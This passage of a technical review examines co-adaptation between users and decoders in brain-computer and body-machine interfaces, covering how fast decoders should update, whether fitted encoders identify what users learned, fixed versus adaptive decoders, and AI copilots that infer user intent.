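### The cursor experiment

The experiment's results appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and Madduri's thesis describes the design and findings. Gillam reports that Orsborn, one of the leaders of the work, called it perhaps the first to bring game theory into neural engineering. That description is generous, since Müller and colleagues had modelled the two learners mathematically in 2017.

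Fourteen people with no known movement disorders each did 16 of the five-minute trials, in two blocks of eight. Each block contained every combination of fast or slow updating, a high or low penalty on the decoder's settings, and two random starting decoders, one with all positive numbers and one with all negative numbers. The target moved along a different, unpredictable path in each trial.

Tracking improved significantly more within a trial when the decoder updated slowly (p = 0.0001). In pilot tests, Madduri had also tried f = 0.5, which did not differ significantly from 0.25. Only 0.75 was harmful. So the experiment does not support a general rule that slower is better, and it did not include a fixed decoder.

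Madduri also estimated each person's encoder from every twenty seconds of data, by regressing muscle activity on the target's movement and the cursor's error. The encoders changed less over a trial when the decoder was fast. (This assumes that the estimate really captures the user's side: Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, disputes it.)

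The simple model without penalties correctly predicts that a faster decoder does more of the adapting and leaves less for the person to do. But it also predicts that people eventually track equally well whatever the decoder's speed, and they tracked worse with the faster one. Something about the faster decoder must have interfered with their tracking.

People may have been unable to learn a mapping that changed so much every twenty seconds. Noise in the decoder's fits could also have harmed tracking directly, even if people were learning as well as the circumstances allowed. Twenty seconds of muscle activity never gives a perfect fit, and the fast decoder moves most of the way to each new fit. If the errors in successive fits are independent, its settings will scatter about twice as widely as the slow decoder's. Madduri also suggests that slow updating is less affected by random fluctuations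 in the muscle signals or changes in a person's effort. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

People learned something that lasted beyond a single trial, since tracking was better in the second block than in the first even though the decoder started afresh in every trial. They had probably found strategies that worked with a range of decoders. Some treated the wrist as a joystick, others opened and closed their fists, and some waved their hands.

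#### Making people work harder without worse tracking

As the model predicts, the higher penalty, ten times the lower one, produced smaller decoder settings and larger encoders, with no significant effect on tracking error. "Effort" means the overall size of the estimated encoder, which is roughly how much muscle signal a person produces for a given movement or error. Madduri did not measure how tiring the task was.

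Madduri chose the two penalties after pilot tests, partly because neither seemed to affect tracking error. The unchanged tracking in the experiment therefore shows that engineers can find a range of penalties that shifts effort onto the user with little loss of measured performance, but not that penalties are harmless in general.

The cursor did move more slowly under the higher penalty, because people did not fully make up for the weaker decoder. When the decoder became more powerful, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some kept up their effort and let it go faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri suggests that these differences reflect personal preferences about effort and speed. They may, but the 14 people were grouped by eye, and someone might keep tensing just as hard out of habit.

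Madduri sees uses for this kind of influence beyond rehabilitation, such as an everyday controller that lets its user save energy. The decoder's objective changes how the user behaves without requiring any change in what the user wants. But a designer who looked only at tracking error would not know that the user was working harder.

The two starting decoders made no difference to performance. In the model, starting the decoder with the opposite sign can completely reverse how people use their muscles, as in the last row of the table. In real people, the starting decoder had only a slight effect on how they ended up using their muscles. Madduri attributes this to people's existing bias towards some strategies, which the model leaves out.

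### Earlier experiments on updating speed

In an earlier study from 2009, Danziger and colleagues worked with people who controlled a device through sensors that tracked their movements. The program either corrected the mapping from movements to device commands gradually or solved for a new one outright. According to Madduri and colleagues, users struggled when the interface adapted rapidly.

In 2017, Müller and colleagues built the closest forerunner of Madduri's model, in which two linear learners share a single cost function. They tested it on people using a mouse to track a target in one dimension and confirmed that performance was best when the decoder's learning rate was within a certain range, so a decoder can learn too slowly as well as too fast.

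Couraud and colleagues (2018) looked at both ends of that range in *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system*. Their program reconstructed the force at the wrist from muscle signals by giving each muscle a direction of pull. They then rotated those directions, which made the cursor veer off course, and let the person and the machine both correct for it. They chose this disturbance because good models of how people adapt to it already existed. In simulations, the machine learning rate that gave the smallest final error also made adaptation slow and incomplete. Higher rates sped adaptation up but amplified noise, and tests on people supported these results. A variable rate combined the advantages of low and high rates. It worked best when the machine could adjust it separately for different directions of movement, so that a correction in one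 direction did not disrupt control in the others.

*Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* (Shanechi et al., 2016) compared SmoothBatch, which updated a brain implant's decoder every 90 seconds, with updates driven by individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses of single neurons. With the rest of the decoder unchanged, the spike-driven version reached 90% of its best performance sooner.

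A decoder can update often without moving far at each update, though. After 100 updates that each move it 1% of the way to a new fit, a decoder keeps 37% of its original settings, while a single update with f = 0.75 leaves 25%. Many small corrections can average out noise and change the mapping smoothly, whereas Madduri's fast decoder changed abruptly every twenty seconds. Madduri also points out that people and animals with implants usually have more experience than the 14 newcomers in the cursor task. Shanechi and colleagues measured how quickly performance rose, and a decoder can raise performance largely by itself, so their result is good evidence about calibration but weaker evidence about learning in the brain.

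Two sets of monkey experiments do concern what the brain learned. In 2002, Taylor and colleagues repeatedly refitted a decoder to track changes in how the recorded neurons responded to movement. The monkeys came to need fewer neurons for successful control. In 2014, Orsborn and colleagues reported that monkeys could form a stable encoder even while the decoder adapted. Monkeys with stable encoders performed well, regained their skill quickly each day, and kept it when the context changed. The amount of decoder adaptation also affected how much the encoder changed. An adapting decoder therefore does not necessarily prevent the brain from learning, but it influences what there is to learn.

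### The user's learning rate is more than one number

The one-dimensional model gives the person a single learning rate, but Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, describe learning on at least two timescales. If experimenters rotate the relationship between neural activity and cursor movement, the brain can usually compensate within tens to hundreds of attempts, largely by aiming somewhere else. Learning a new mapping from scratch takes several days of practice, and sleep may help. People and animals can later recall a mapping learned this way, and it resists interference. Some mappings are also much harder than others for a brain to learn.

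Progress can be even slower with more complicated devices. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* (Hiremath, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a person with tetraplegia who controlled a robotic arm in three dimensions within a single session but needed 66 days of training to control it in seven dimensions.

Five-minute trials mostly capture quick learning, such as re-aiming from minute to minute. A decoder that suits this kind of learning might still change too much from day to day for the user to form a lasting skill. Conversely, a decoder that stays fixed for a week gives the user something stable to learn but can't follow signals that drift during that week.

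The best speed may therefore change with practice. Madduri suggests updating much more slowly at the start, when people are trying out different movements and the decoder could easily fit a strategy they are about to drop. But beginners also have the most to gain from a decoder that becomes usable quickly. Madduri and colleagues report that how often the decoder updates affects people's engagement during their first calibration. Someone who can't move the cursor at all may stop trying. In follow-up work in the same laboratory, Pfister adjusted the learning rate while people used the interface. Madduri describes the choice between speeding up and slowing down with practice as still open.

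One common way to combine the two needs is to adapt first and then stop. In the monkey experiments that used SmoothBatch for comparison, the researchers trained the decoder at the beginning of each day and then held it fixed. The animals had a stable mapping for the rest of the session but got a new one the next morning. Silversmith and colleagues (2020) instead kept updating the decoder across days for a person paralyzed in all four limbs. Performance stayed consistent for months. Once the person had a stable way of steering the cursor, they could add a mouse click without disturbing it.

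Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns the user a target, so an implant that recalibrates itself has to infer where the user meant to go. By 2025, researchers had shown that a program could recalibrate a cursor from ordinary use by working out afterwards where the person had probably been heading and refitting the decoder as if that guess were right. People then don't have to stop for a calibration task, but the program infers their intention partly from the movements of a cursor that the decoder itself controls. While control is good, most of the guesses will be right. If the signals have drifted so far that the cursor keeps ending up in the wrong place, the program may mistake that place for the goal, and a faster learning rate would then build the mistake into the decoder sooner.

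## Measuring which side has changed

Suppose someone using a brain implant hits twice as many targets after a week of practice. Merel and colleagues list four possible explanations. The decoder alone may have adapted. The person may have learned to use a fixed decoder. Both may have changed, but with no better result than if only one had. Or both may have changed and reached a level that neither would have reached alone. Merel and colleagues think published results hint at the last of these, but even when both sides have clearly adapted, it is hard to say which one drove the improvement.

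Their theory also implies that an experiment claiming a joint gain would have to compare an adaptive decoder with a very good fixed one. Under the theory's assumptions, which include knowing the user's objective and the limits on what the user can learn, co-adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder once the user has fully learned it. Merel and colleagues tested part of the theory with volunteers whose body movements drove simulated neurons. People learned to use the decoders that the theory recommended, and in most cases did better with them than with decoders based on their natural movements. The comparison did not include an adaptive decoder.

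Madduri's evidence about how people adapted in the cursor task depends on encoders estimated by regression, but Waggoner argues that such estimates do not identify what the person learned.

### What a fitted encoder can hide

Let x be what the person responds to, such as the positions of the target and the cursor, and let u be the muscle signals. The person follows an unknown policy, which may change over time. In each window of data, the decoder stays fixed and the analyst finds the matrix Ê that minimizes the sum of ‖u − Êx‖². Waggoner asks whether the resulting series of estimates determines the person's series of policies.

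Waggoner's theorem assumes that the decoder changes over time and that each estimate comes from a finite window. It also assumes that each new state of the task depends on the previous state, the decoder, the person's policy and some noise. Different series of policies can then produce exactly the same series of estimates. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether two explanations can be distinguished given any amount of data.

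The proof compares two users. One always responds with u = E\*x. The other responds with u = (E\* + Δ)x, where Δ keeps changing but is chosen so that in every window

Σ u xᵀ = E\* Σ x xᵀ

The regression depends only on these two sums, so it gives Ê = E\* for both users.

If x and u are single numbers, the condition is that Δx² sums to zero over the window. Suppose x is always 1 or −1, and someone responds with 0.6x for ten seconds and 0.4x for the next ten. The fitted encoder is 0.5, the same as for someone who responds with 0.5x throughout. If this pattern repeats in every window, the fitted encoder stays at 0.5 and doesn't show that the user is changing.

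The construction is correct, but it hides only certain changes. If Δ is constant within a window and x varies in every direction, the condition means Δ must be zero. So a change stays hidden only if it averages out within the window or affects responses to situations that did not come up. A user whose response changed from 0.5x to 0.7x and stayed there would have a fitted encoder of 0.7. The construction also doesn't depend on feedback, since the same averaging would hide the same change in an open-loop recording.

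### When an unchanged person appears to change

Waggoner also makes the converse claim that a new decoder can change the estimate even if the person's policy is fixed, because it changes the situations the person encounters. This would be a more serious problem for the cursor experiment, but the proof does not establish it. If a person always responds with u = E\*x plus noise unrelated to x, the regression will recover E\* on average, whatever range of x the decoder produces.

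The slope of a fitted line can change with the distribution of the inputs, even when the average response to each input stays the same. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that this happens if and only if the average response is nonlinear.

Take a user who always responds with u = x². The slope of the best line through the origin is

slope = (average of x·u) ÷ (average of x²) = (average of x³) ÷ (average of x²)

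If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is (1/4) ÷ (1/3) = 0.75. If the machine then improves and keeps x between 0 and 0.5, the slope becomes (1/32) ÷ (1/12) = 0.375. The fitted encoder has halved, although the user is following the same rule. Adding an intercept does not help, because the slope still halves, from 1 to 0.5. A good fit does not rule out the problem either, since the line with an intercept accounts for about 94% of the variance in both ranges.

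A decoder that keeps the cursor closer to the target narrows the range of errors in this way. Feedback can also make the regression's fitted slope wrong when the response is linear. If a person's muscle activity drifts for a few seconds, the drift moves the cursor, and the cursor's error then becomes part of x. The noise is then related to x, which biases the slope.

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a regression well specified if it gives the same answer for every acceptable distribution of inputs. An analyst can partly test for this by comparing responses over the same range of inputs. In the example, dropping all the early data with x above 0.5 gives a slope of 0.375 in both periods, and the apparent change disappears. This comparison works only where the two ranges overlap, and it gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

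Willett, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, give an example of how much an unchanged user model can explain. Three people with brain implants steered a cursor in 134 blocks of four to five minutes, with different settings for the cursor's speed and smoothing. The researchers fitted a model of the user to one block from each session. In this model, how hard the user pushes towards the target depends nonlinearly on the distance to it. With the same user parameters, the model accounted for more than 70% of the variance in each of four performance measures across all the blocks. The users may still have changed a little, but most of the differences in performance can be explained without assuming that they did.

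Waggoner did not reanalyse the data from the cursor experiment, so nobody knows how much of the apparent change in people's encoders came from the range of errors they faced. People may have adopted a new rule or applied the same rule to new situations.

### Freezing the machine

More regression on the same recordings won't settle this, so experimenters have to intervene. The simplest intervention is to stop the machine's updates and watch the person. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) fitted a decoder for each of two monkeys and left it unchanged for up to 19 days. They checked that they were recording the same neurons each day, 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other. Both monkeys became faster and more accurate, and eventually performed well from the first minutes of a session. Since the decoder and the set of neurons stayed the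 same, the monkeys must have learned.

One of the monkeys learned to use a decoder whose weights had been shuffled between neurons, so that the decoder no longer predicted arm movements. From the third day to the eighth, the monkey completed 94% of trials correctly.

Ganguly and Carmena also measured each neuron's preferred direction, the direction of movement for which it fires most. They estimated it by regression on closed-loop data, so it could seem to shift just because the cursor was taking a different path. They therefore repeated the analysis using the cursor's actual movements, and the tuning still changed as the monkeys learned. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the study, discusses how to assess such tuning.

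Freezing the machine cannot show how much the person would have learned from one that kept updating. When Ganguly and Carmena refitted the decoder every day, performance was more variable and no stable pattern of neural activity emerged. Freezing a machine may therefore produce learning that would not have happened in the original loop. Freezing also doesn't stop the recorded signals from drifting, so performance can fall even if the person's skill hasn't. The corresponding test for an AI assistant is to ask people to judge the same saved answers again.

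### Bringing back an earlier machine

In the one-dimensional model, two users who both start with E and D at 0.5 can end up exactly on target with different encoders, because each has a matching decoder. If the engineers restore the original decoder, the difference becomes visible. The user with E = 0.67 gets a third of the way to the target, and the user with E = 1.49 gets three-quarters of the way.

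After a monkey had mastered one decoder, Ganguly and Carmena replaced it with a newly fitted one. Performance fell, then recovered quickly when they restored the old decoder, because the monkey had learned to use that decoder's particular weights. One monkey then practised with an old and a new decoder every day. By the fourth day, it was completing 97.5% of trials with the new one and 99% with the old one. A test with only the old decoder would not have shown what the monkey had learned about the new one.

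Performance on an earlier machine can also recover without the brain returning to its earlier state. In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig and colleagues, 2024), three monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one, and then went back to the familiar one, over 43 sessions. Their performance returned to roughly its earlier level, but their neural activity did not. The researchers fed the activity from after the switch back into the new decoder offline and found that it would have moved the cursor towards the target better than activity from before the monkeys learned that decoder. Most of this change was in activity patterns that had no effect on the cursor under the familiar decoder, so the monkeys could keep it without steering any worse.

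### Making random changes to the machine

An adaptive machine's updates depend on what the person has been doing, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Waggoner suggests adding a small random change δ to the decoder D, with δ independent of the person. If people's average response differs between values of δ, δ must have caused the difference. Repeating this test early and late in training could show whether people's responses have changed.

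Small probes can still mislead when responses are nonlinear. When u = x², a small change in x changes u by about 2x times that amount. This factor is 1 at x = 0.5, the middle of the original range, but 0.5 at x = 0.25, the middle of the narrower range. The probes would therefore suggest that the user's sensitivity had halved, the same mistake as before. To avoid it, the experimenter has to compare responses at the same values of x or use probes large enough to cover the same range, but the person may learn from large probes. Waggoner proposes the method without testing it.

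Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm*, used a much larger disturbance but also chose it at random. Monkeys steered a cursor in three dimensions with about 40 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster. The decoder treated each unit as a vote for movement in a certain direction. The researchers rotated the directions of a random 25% or 50% of the units by 90°, which pushed the cursor off course. Over the session, the average error fell from 6.5 to 3.3 mm with a quarter of the units rotated, and from 15.8 to 12.7 mm with half rotated. The altered decoder stayed fixed throughout, so the improvement came from the monkeys.

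The unrotated units served as a comparison group within the same brain. If a monkey aims to one side of a target to compensate, all its units will seem to have new preferred directions relative to that target, even if each still responds to the monkey's aim as before. Preferred directions shifted across the whole population, by an average of 6.4° in the 25% experiments and 18.9° in the 50% experiments. But the rotated units shifted about 5° more than the others in both, which a general change of aim could not explain. The monkeys had apparently changed their aim and, to a smaller extent, how particular units responded.

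These results show that the brain can adapt when someone disturbs the decoder, but not how much it was adapting before the disturbance, which is what an engineer with an ordinary co-adaptive interface would want to know.

### Comparing people outside the loop and following up

People can improve as they get used to the task, or get worse as they tire, whatever the machine does. Randomly giving some people a machine that does not adapt shows how much of the change depends on the machine's adaptation. A stricter comparison would give some people the series of decoders that the machine produced for somebody else. They would face just as much change, but the machine would not be responding to them. For a recommender feed, a different comparison uses a simulated user with fixed behaviour, so that only the feed can change. Comparisons between groups estimate average effects, so they can't show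 what happened to a particular person.

Following people up after exposure ends helps separate temporary compensation from lasting change. When Jarosiewicz and colleagues restored the original decoder, the monkeys' cursors veered off course again for a while. This after-effect is good evidence that the monkeys had been compensating, since the decoder was back to normal. Finding no after-effect would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because someone who has learned two decoders may be able to switch between them.

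*Neural excursions from manifold structure explain patterns of learning* describes a useful design for this. On one day, 32 people learned to control a cursor whose direction was rotated by 45°, and then practised without the rotation until they had readjusted. The next day they faced the same rotation. If someone learns it faster the second time, they have retained something that their performance without the rotation did not reveal.

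The right delay depends on what people might have learned. For example, Dadarlat and colleagues say that decoders that require neurons to fire together in new combinations take several days of training. Losey and colleagues looked only at the first hour or so after learning, and they say the trace they found might disappear later.

### Why objectives are harder to identify

Even a complete record of how a person responds may not reveal what they want. In the bar experiment, three terms of the person's cost, (7/30)m² − (22/75)m + 12/125, depended only on the machine's number m and not on the person's position h. When the machine holds m fixed, these terms are constant and don't affect the person's choice. Replacing them with ½m² leaves the person's best response at h = m/3 − 2/15 for every value of m, but it moves the person's preferred outcome from (h, m) = (0.1, 0.7) to (−0.15, −0.05). A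 machine that perfectly recorded the person's response to every fixed value of m still could not determine from those responses whether the person wanted m to be 0.7 or −0.05.

An experiment in which the machine copies the person instead of holding still can separate these two objectives, because someone with the original objective will settle at 0.2 and someone with the new one at −0.1. This works only if the person is minimising an objective and has found the minimum.

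Without that assumption, there are many more possibilities. Suppose someone consistently moves a cursor 80% of the way to a target, with D = 1. They may be minimising error plus effort, with an effort penalty of 0.25, or they may not mind the effort but consider 80% good enough. If the engineers double D, the person who minds effort will get 94% of the way, and the one who is satisfied with 80% will stay there. But someone who is still learning could produce either result. Waggoner similarly points out that a fixed policy in changing conditions, delayed adaptation, or a different kind of effort penalty could all produce the same fitted encoders in the cursor experiment, so the encoders do not identify a unique cost function.

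The ambiguity matters more when a machine treats behaviour as a sign of success. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that an AI-assisted interface could adapt towards lower effort and quicker acceptance of its suggestions while its user loses agency. If a user starts to accept suggestions more quickly, the suggestions may have improved, the user may have stopped checking them, or the user may have come to care less about choosing their own words. A log of accepted suggestions could look the same in all three cases.

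## Deciding what the person is asked to learn

If a decoder never changes, its user has to do all the learning. Engineers can instead let the decoder adapt to the user's habits, so the user has less to learn, or choose a decoder based on what the user could learn. The choice affects which skill the user develops, even when the cursor reaches its targets equally well.

### Mastering a fixed decoder

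Ganguly and Carmena's experiment, in which they trained monkeys for up to 19 days, shows what a user can gain from a fixed decoder. They recorded neurons while each monkey moved its arm in a robotic frame, and fitted a decoder that predicted shoulder and elbow angles. They then restrained the arm and used the decoder to move a cursor. The neurons' preferred directions shifted at first, and settled at about the time performance levelled off. From day 9 to day 19, 14 of one monkey's 15 neurons showed no significant change. The monkeys used the cursor for only about two hours a day, and the same neurons helped to control the arm for the rest of the day.

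The skill depended on the whole group of neurons. When the researchers removed three at random from the decoder, accuracy fell by more than half, and successful trials took 5.3 seconds instead of 2.5. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* (Orsborn and Carmena, 2013) adds that learning affected neurons outside the decoder. As monkeys became proficient, the activity of those neurons came to vary less with the cursor's direction than that of the neurons that moved the cursor.

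Ganguly and Carmena could keep the decoder fixed because they chose a few neurons that they could record for weeks. When recordings are less stable, engineers have to recalibrate the decoder, but the user can still develop a lasting skill. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex during typing skill acquisition* (2026) describes a man with tetraplegia who typed by attempting finger movements. With practice, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The team recalibrated the decoder every day to compensate for drifting signals but kept its architecture the same. Decoding accuracy stayed steady, so most of the gain in speed probably came from him.

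In the monkey study, daily refitting prevented a stable pattern from forming because it changed the weights on neurons that had not changed, so the monkeys got a slightly different device each morning. But the typist's recalibrations were meant to keep the same attempted movement producing the same key. The relationship the person is learning has to stay constant, and sometimes the decoder must change to preserve it.

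### Working out the best decoder in advance

Merel and colleagues argued in 2015 that engineers could calculate, before the person starts, which decoder is worth mastering. In their argument, each pair of encoder and decoder, (E, D), has a loss. Co-adaptation ends at some pair, and its loss can't be lower than that of the best pair, (E\*, D\*). If the engineers install D\* at the start and the person learns it fully, the person reaches E\*, so co-adaptation can at best match the resulting loss.

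A small example shows what the engineers would gain. Someone wants to convey a position, with a variance of 1, through two signals. The first is the one they habitually use, and its noise has a variance of 1. The second is unfamiliar but quieter, with a noise variance of 0.25. The person can divide a limited amount of signal strength between them, so that a₁² + a₂² = 1. With the best decoder for a given division, the mean squared error is

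error = 1 ÷ (1 + a₁² + 4a₂²)

This is 0.5 if the person uses only the habitual signal and 0.2 if they use only the quieter one.

A decoder fitted to someone who uses only the habitual signal will give the quieter one no weight. The person then gains nothing by trying the quieter signal, so refitting the decoder changes nothing and the error stays at 0.5. But if the person puts even 1% as much into the quieter signal as into the habitual one, the refitted decoder will give it 4% as much weight, because its noise variance is a quarter as large. A person who adjusts perfectly to the new weights will then put 4% as much into it, and the ratio will quadruple again in the next round. The error barely changes in the first two rounds, but after five it is 0.20. Engineers who knew the noise levels could have installed the final decoder immediately.

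The decoders Merel and colleagues calculated were Kalman filters, which combine the latest signals with an expectation about how the cursor moves. The calculation minimised the squared error but penalised encoders that needed very strong signals or differed too much from the natural correlations between neurons. Without such a limit, the best encoder would use infinitely strong signals.

To test this with simulated neurons, they needed a task in which the natural movement was a poor choice, so they made the obvious way of steering the cursor, moving both hands sideways, noisy. People's estimated encoders correlated well with the ones the theory recommended. In one of the three versions, two people naturally moved mostly one hand, which changed the distance between their hands. That distance happened to carry a strong signal, so a decoder based on their natural movements was already good,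 and the calculated decoder was little better.

Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be too hard, or that engineers may not know the user's objective or what the user is able to learn. They reply that such ignorance can also make an adaptive decoder perform badly. That is fair, but an adaptive decoder can at least respond when the engineers' assumptions turn out to be wrong. Merel and colleagues also compare only the final results, leaving out the days a person might spend struggling with an unfamiliar decoder. And if the signals drift, the best decoder may stop being the best within days.

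### When co-adaptation beats a fixed decoder

Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that co-adaptation outperforms a fixed decoder with high probability if a certain condition holds. The result covers tasks whose possible outputs can be listed, such as keys on a keyboard, and the machine does not need to know what the user intends. The condition is

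co-adaptive loss + ℓM√(2T ln(2/δ)) < lowest expected loss with the fixed decoder

Here T is the number of steps and δ is the accepted chance that the conclusion is wrong. Changing one step can change the total loss by at most ℓ, and M measures how strongly later steps depend on earlier ones. If each mistake costs 1 and the steps are independent, ℓ and M are both 1. Over 10,000 steps with δ = 0.05, the margin is then about 272. If the fewest mistakes a user could expect with the fixed decoder were 1,000, co-adaptation would have to produce fewer than 728 to satisfy the condition.

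The two results are compatible because they concern different fixed decoders. Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best fixed decoder, while Rabadi compares it with whichever fixed decoder is chosen. In the example with two signals, a fixed decoder that uses only the habitual signal leaves an error of 0.5, which co-adaptation can reduce to 0.2. If the fixed decoder uses only the quieter signal, co-adaptation can at best match it. Rabadi also drops the assumption that the machine knows the user's loss function, which makes the result apply more widely, but co-adaptation does better there because of the fixed decoder it is compared with.

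Rabadi admits that the right-hand side of the condition is usually unknown. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the loss for one user strategy at a time and then applies the bound to whichever strategy was best in hindsight. Someone guessing coin flips can expect to get half wrong, yet among all possible sequences of guesses, one gets every flip right. The bound would hold for a strategy chosen in advance, but covering the best one in hindsight would need a larger margin.

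### Anticipating what the user will learn

A decoder can also keep adapting while allowing for its user's learning. In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) modelled the user and the decoder as two controllers, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. They changed the decoder's update rule to account for the user's changing encoder, and found that this could improve co-adaptation in simulation.

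Such a rule could prevent the overshoot that occurs when both sides correct the same error. If the cursor is 0.1 short of the target and the person is about to correct 0.06 of that, the decoder supplies only the remaining 0.04. But this depends on predicting the person's correction well. If the person stops to rest, the anticipating decoder leaves the cursor 0.06 short, while an ordinary one would have put it on the target.

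This kind of anticipation makes it easier for the two learners to reach whatever outcome they are already heading toward. Calculating D\* in advance leads the person more, because it can direct them to a way of using the device that they would not have found on their own.

### Following the person's habits

De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020), in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, tested an interface that adapts to its user's movements. Twenty people controlled a cursor with eight signals from four motion sensors strapped to their arms. Each person first moved their arms freely for 35 seconds, and the program found the two combinations of signals that varied most and assigned one to each screen axis. Ten people kept this mapping for the whole experiment. For the other ten, the program kept updating the mapping from their latest movements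 during 18 minutes of reaching practice, then froze it for the last minute and for a new task in which they tracked a moving target.

Both groups quickly got faster at reaching. People with the fixed mapping learned to move in ways that only partly matched it, so they kept making some arm movements that had no effect on the cursor. The adaptive mapping reduced this mismatch. People who used it moved more efficiently, and their skill carried over to the new task just as well.

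De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, measures efficiency as the share of a movement that gets through the interface. If q is the movement and B is the mapping, this is

r = ‖Bq‖² ÷ ‖q‖²

In a simpler case, there are two body signals and the interface responds only to the first. For the movement q = (3, 4), the efficiency is 9/25, or 36%. The person could raise it to 100% by moving only along the first signal. The interface could also raise it to 100%, without any change by the person, by responding only to movement along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The greater efficiency with an adaptive mapping helps someone who wants to control a wheelchair with little effort, but it is not evidence that they have learned more.

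De Santis also simulated people learning to use fixed and adaptive interfaces, and describes the results as an "empirical proof" that co-adaptation is better than learning by the user alone. The result is less general than it sounds, because the simulated user learns by being rewarded for efficiency, which an interface that follows the user is designed to provide. It also doesn't contradict Merel and colleagues, since a fixed interface based on someone's first movements may not be the best fixed interface.

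In rehabilitation, an interface that follows the person's movements may be the wrong choice. If someone has stopped using a weak arm, the interface will learn to work without that arm. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi suggest that the interface should instead draw people away from their established pattern and towards the movements they need to recover.

### How far the brain will follow a decoder

A decoder can lead people only to activity that their brains can produce. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested this limit in two monkeys. They recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes each day and found that ten patterns of coordinated firing captured most of the neurons' shared activity. They then gave the monkeys one of two kinds of new decoder. One kind kept the existing patterns but changed how each one moved the cursor. The other worked well only if the monkeys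 produced new patterns.

For example, suppose two neurons, A and B, always fire at the same rate, and the cursor moves right when A + B rises. If the new decoder moves the cursor left instead, the monkey can reuse the activity that used to move it right. But if the new decoder responds to A − B, the cursor won't move until the monkey learns to fire the two neurons at different rates.

The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to learn each new decoder. They regained good control in the 42 analysed sessions that used existing patterns, but performed poorly throughout the 54 that required new ones. Sadtler and colleagues had matched the two kinds of decoder for how much they disrupted control at first, so initial difficulty alone does not explain the difference. When the researchers restored the original decoder, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it after the sessions that used existing patterns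 but not after the others, which is consistent with the difference in learning.

A 2018 analysis by the same group, with a third monkey added, examined how the animals learned the easier decoders. Over 48 experiments, the monkeys mostly kept the same repertoire of activity and reassigned it to different movements, which did not fully restore their performance. New combinations of the familiar patterns would have moved the cursor much faster without exceeding ordinary limits on firing rates, but the monkeys did not produce them within the one or two hours available.

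People may face similar limits. Sakellaridi et al. (2019) altered a decoder driven by the anterior intraparietal area, a part of the human brain involved in planning actions. The area failed to adapt when no change of mental strategy could compensate for the alteration, though the researchers say more training might have helped.

More training did help monkeys in a 2019 study by Oby and colleagues. After several days of practice, the animals learned to produce new patterns of neural activity to use decoders that required them. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) predicts from simulations that this kind of learning will go better if the decoder tracks the brain's changing patterns. When the simulation froze the decoder's estimate of those patterns, performance got worse even though the decoder's weights could still adapt. No experiment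 has yet tested this prediction with a real interface.

These limits make it harder to find the best fixed decoder, because the encoders a person can learn depend on how long they have to practice. A decoder that reuses existing patterns may be best for a patient who needs to communicate this afternoon. A decoder that needs new patterns might serve the same patient better after a month of practice, but an engineer who judged it after two hours would probably reject it.

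### When software completes the movement

An AI copilot reduces what the person has to learn by guessing their goal and helping them reach it. In 2025, Lee and colleagues combined a copilot with a decoder that read brain activity from scalp electrodes. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network extracted features from the signals, a Kalman filter turned them into movement, and the decoder adapted during use. The copilot helped steer the cursor or a robotic arm.

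| Task | User | Result with the copilot, compared with no copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to targets | People without paralysis | 2.1 times as many targets in a given time |
| Moving a cursor to targets | One person with paralysis | 3.9 times as many |
| Picking up and placing blocks with a robotic arm | The same person | 93% success, compared with being unable to complete the task |

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a robotic arm task with four blocks. The copilot's help is a large, practical gain for someone who could not do the task alone, but it does not show that the person's control of their brain signals improved or that the decoder read them better. Researchers could test how much the copilot achieves by itself by feeding it scrambled brain signals and counting how often it still moves the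 right block to the right place.

The published gains don't show how the person would fare if the copilot guessed wrong. Consider an interface that simply averages the two sides' commands, giving the copilot a weight of β. (Lee's system may combine them differently.) The person pushes towards the intended target with strength s, and the copilot pushes with strength 1 towards whichever target it has inferred. If it has inferred the right one, the cursor moves towards it at a speed of

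(1 − β)s + β

If it has inferred one in the opposite direction, the speed towards the intended target is

(1 − β)s − β

With a weak brain signal of s = 0.3 and β = 0.5, a correct guess by the copilot raises the cursor's speed toward the intended target from 0.3 to 0.65, while a wrong guess moves the cursor away from it at 0.35. The person can overcome a wrong guess only if β is less than s/(1 + s), which is about 0.23 for this signal and 0.5 for a strong signal of s = 1. People with the weakest signals therefore gain the most from correct guesses but are least able to overcome wrong ones.

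If engineers also refit the decoder to the inferred goals, as with implants that recalibrate from ordinary use, the program will misread some corrections. When a person resists a wrong guess about their goal, it will treat the resistance as an attempt to cooperate that was decoded badly. Refitting the decoder on that basis could make the copilot harder to overrule.

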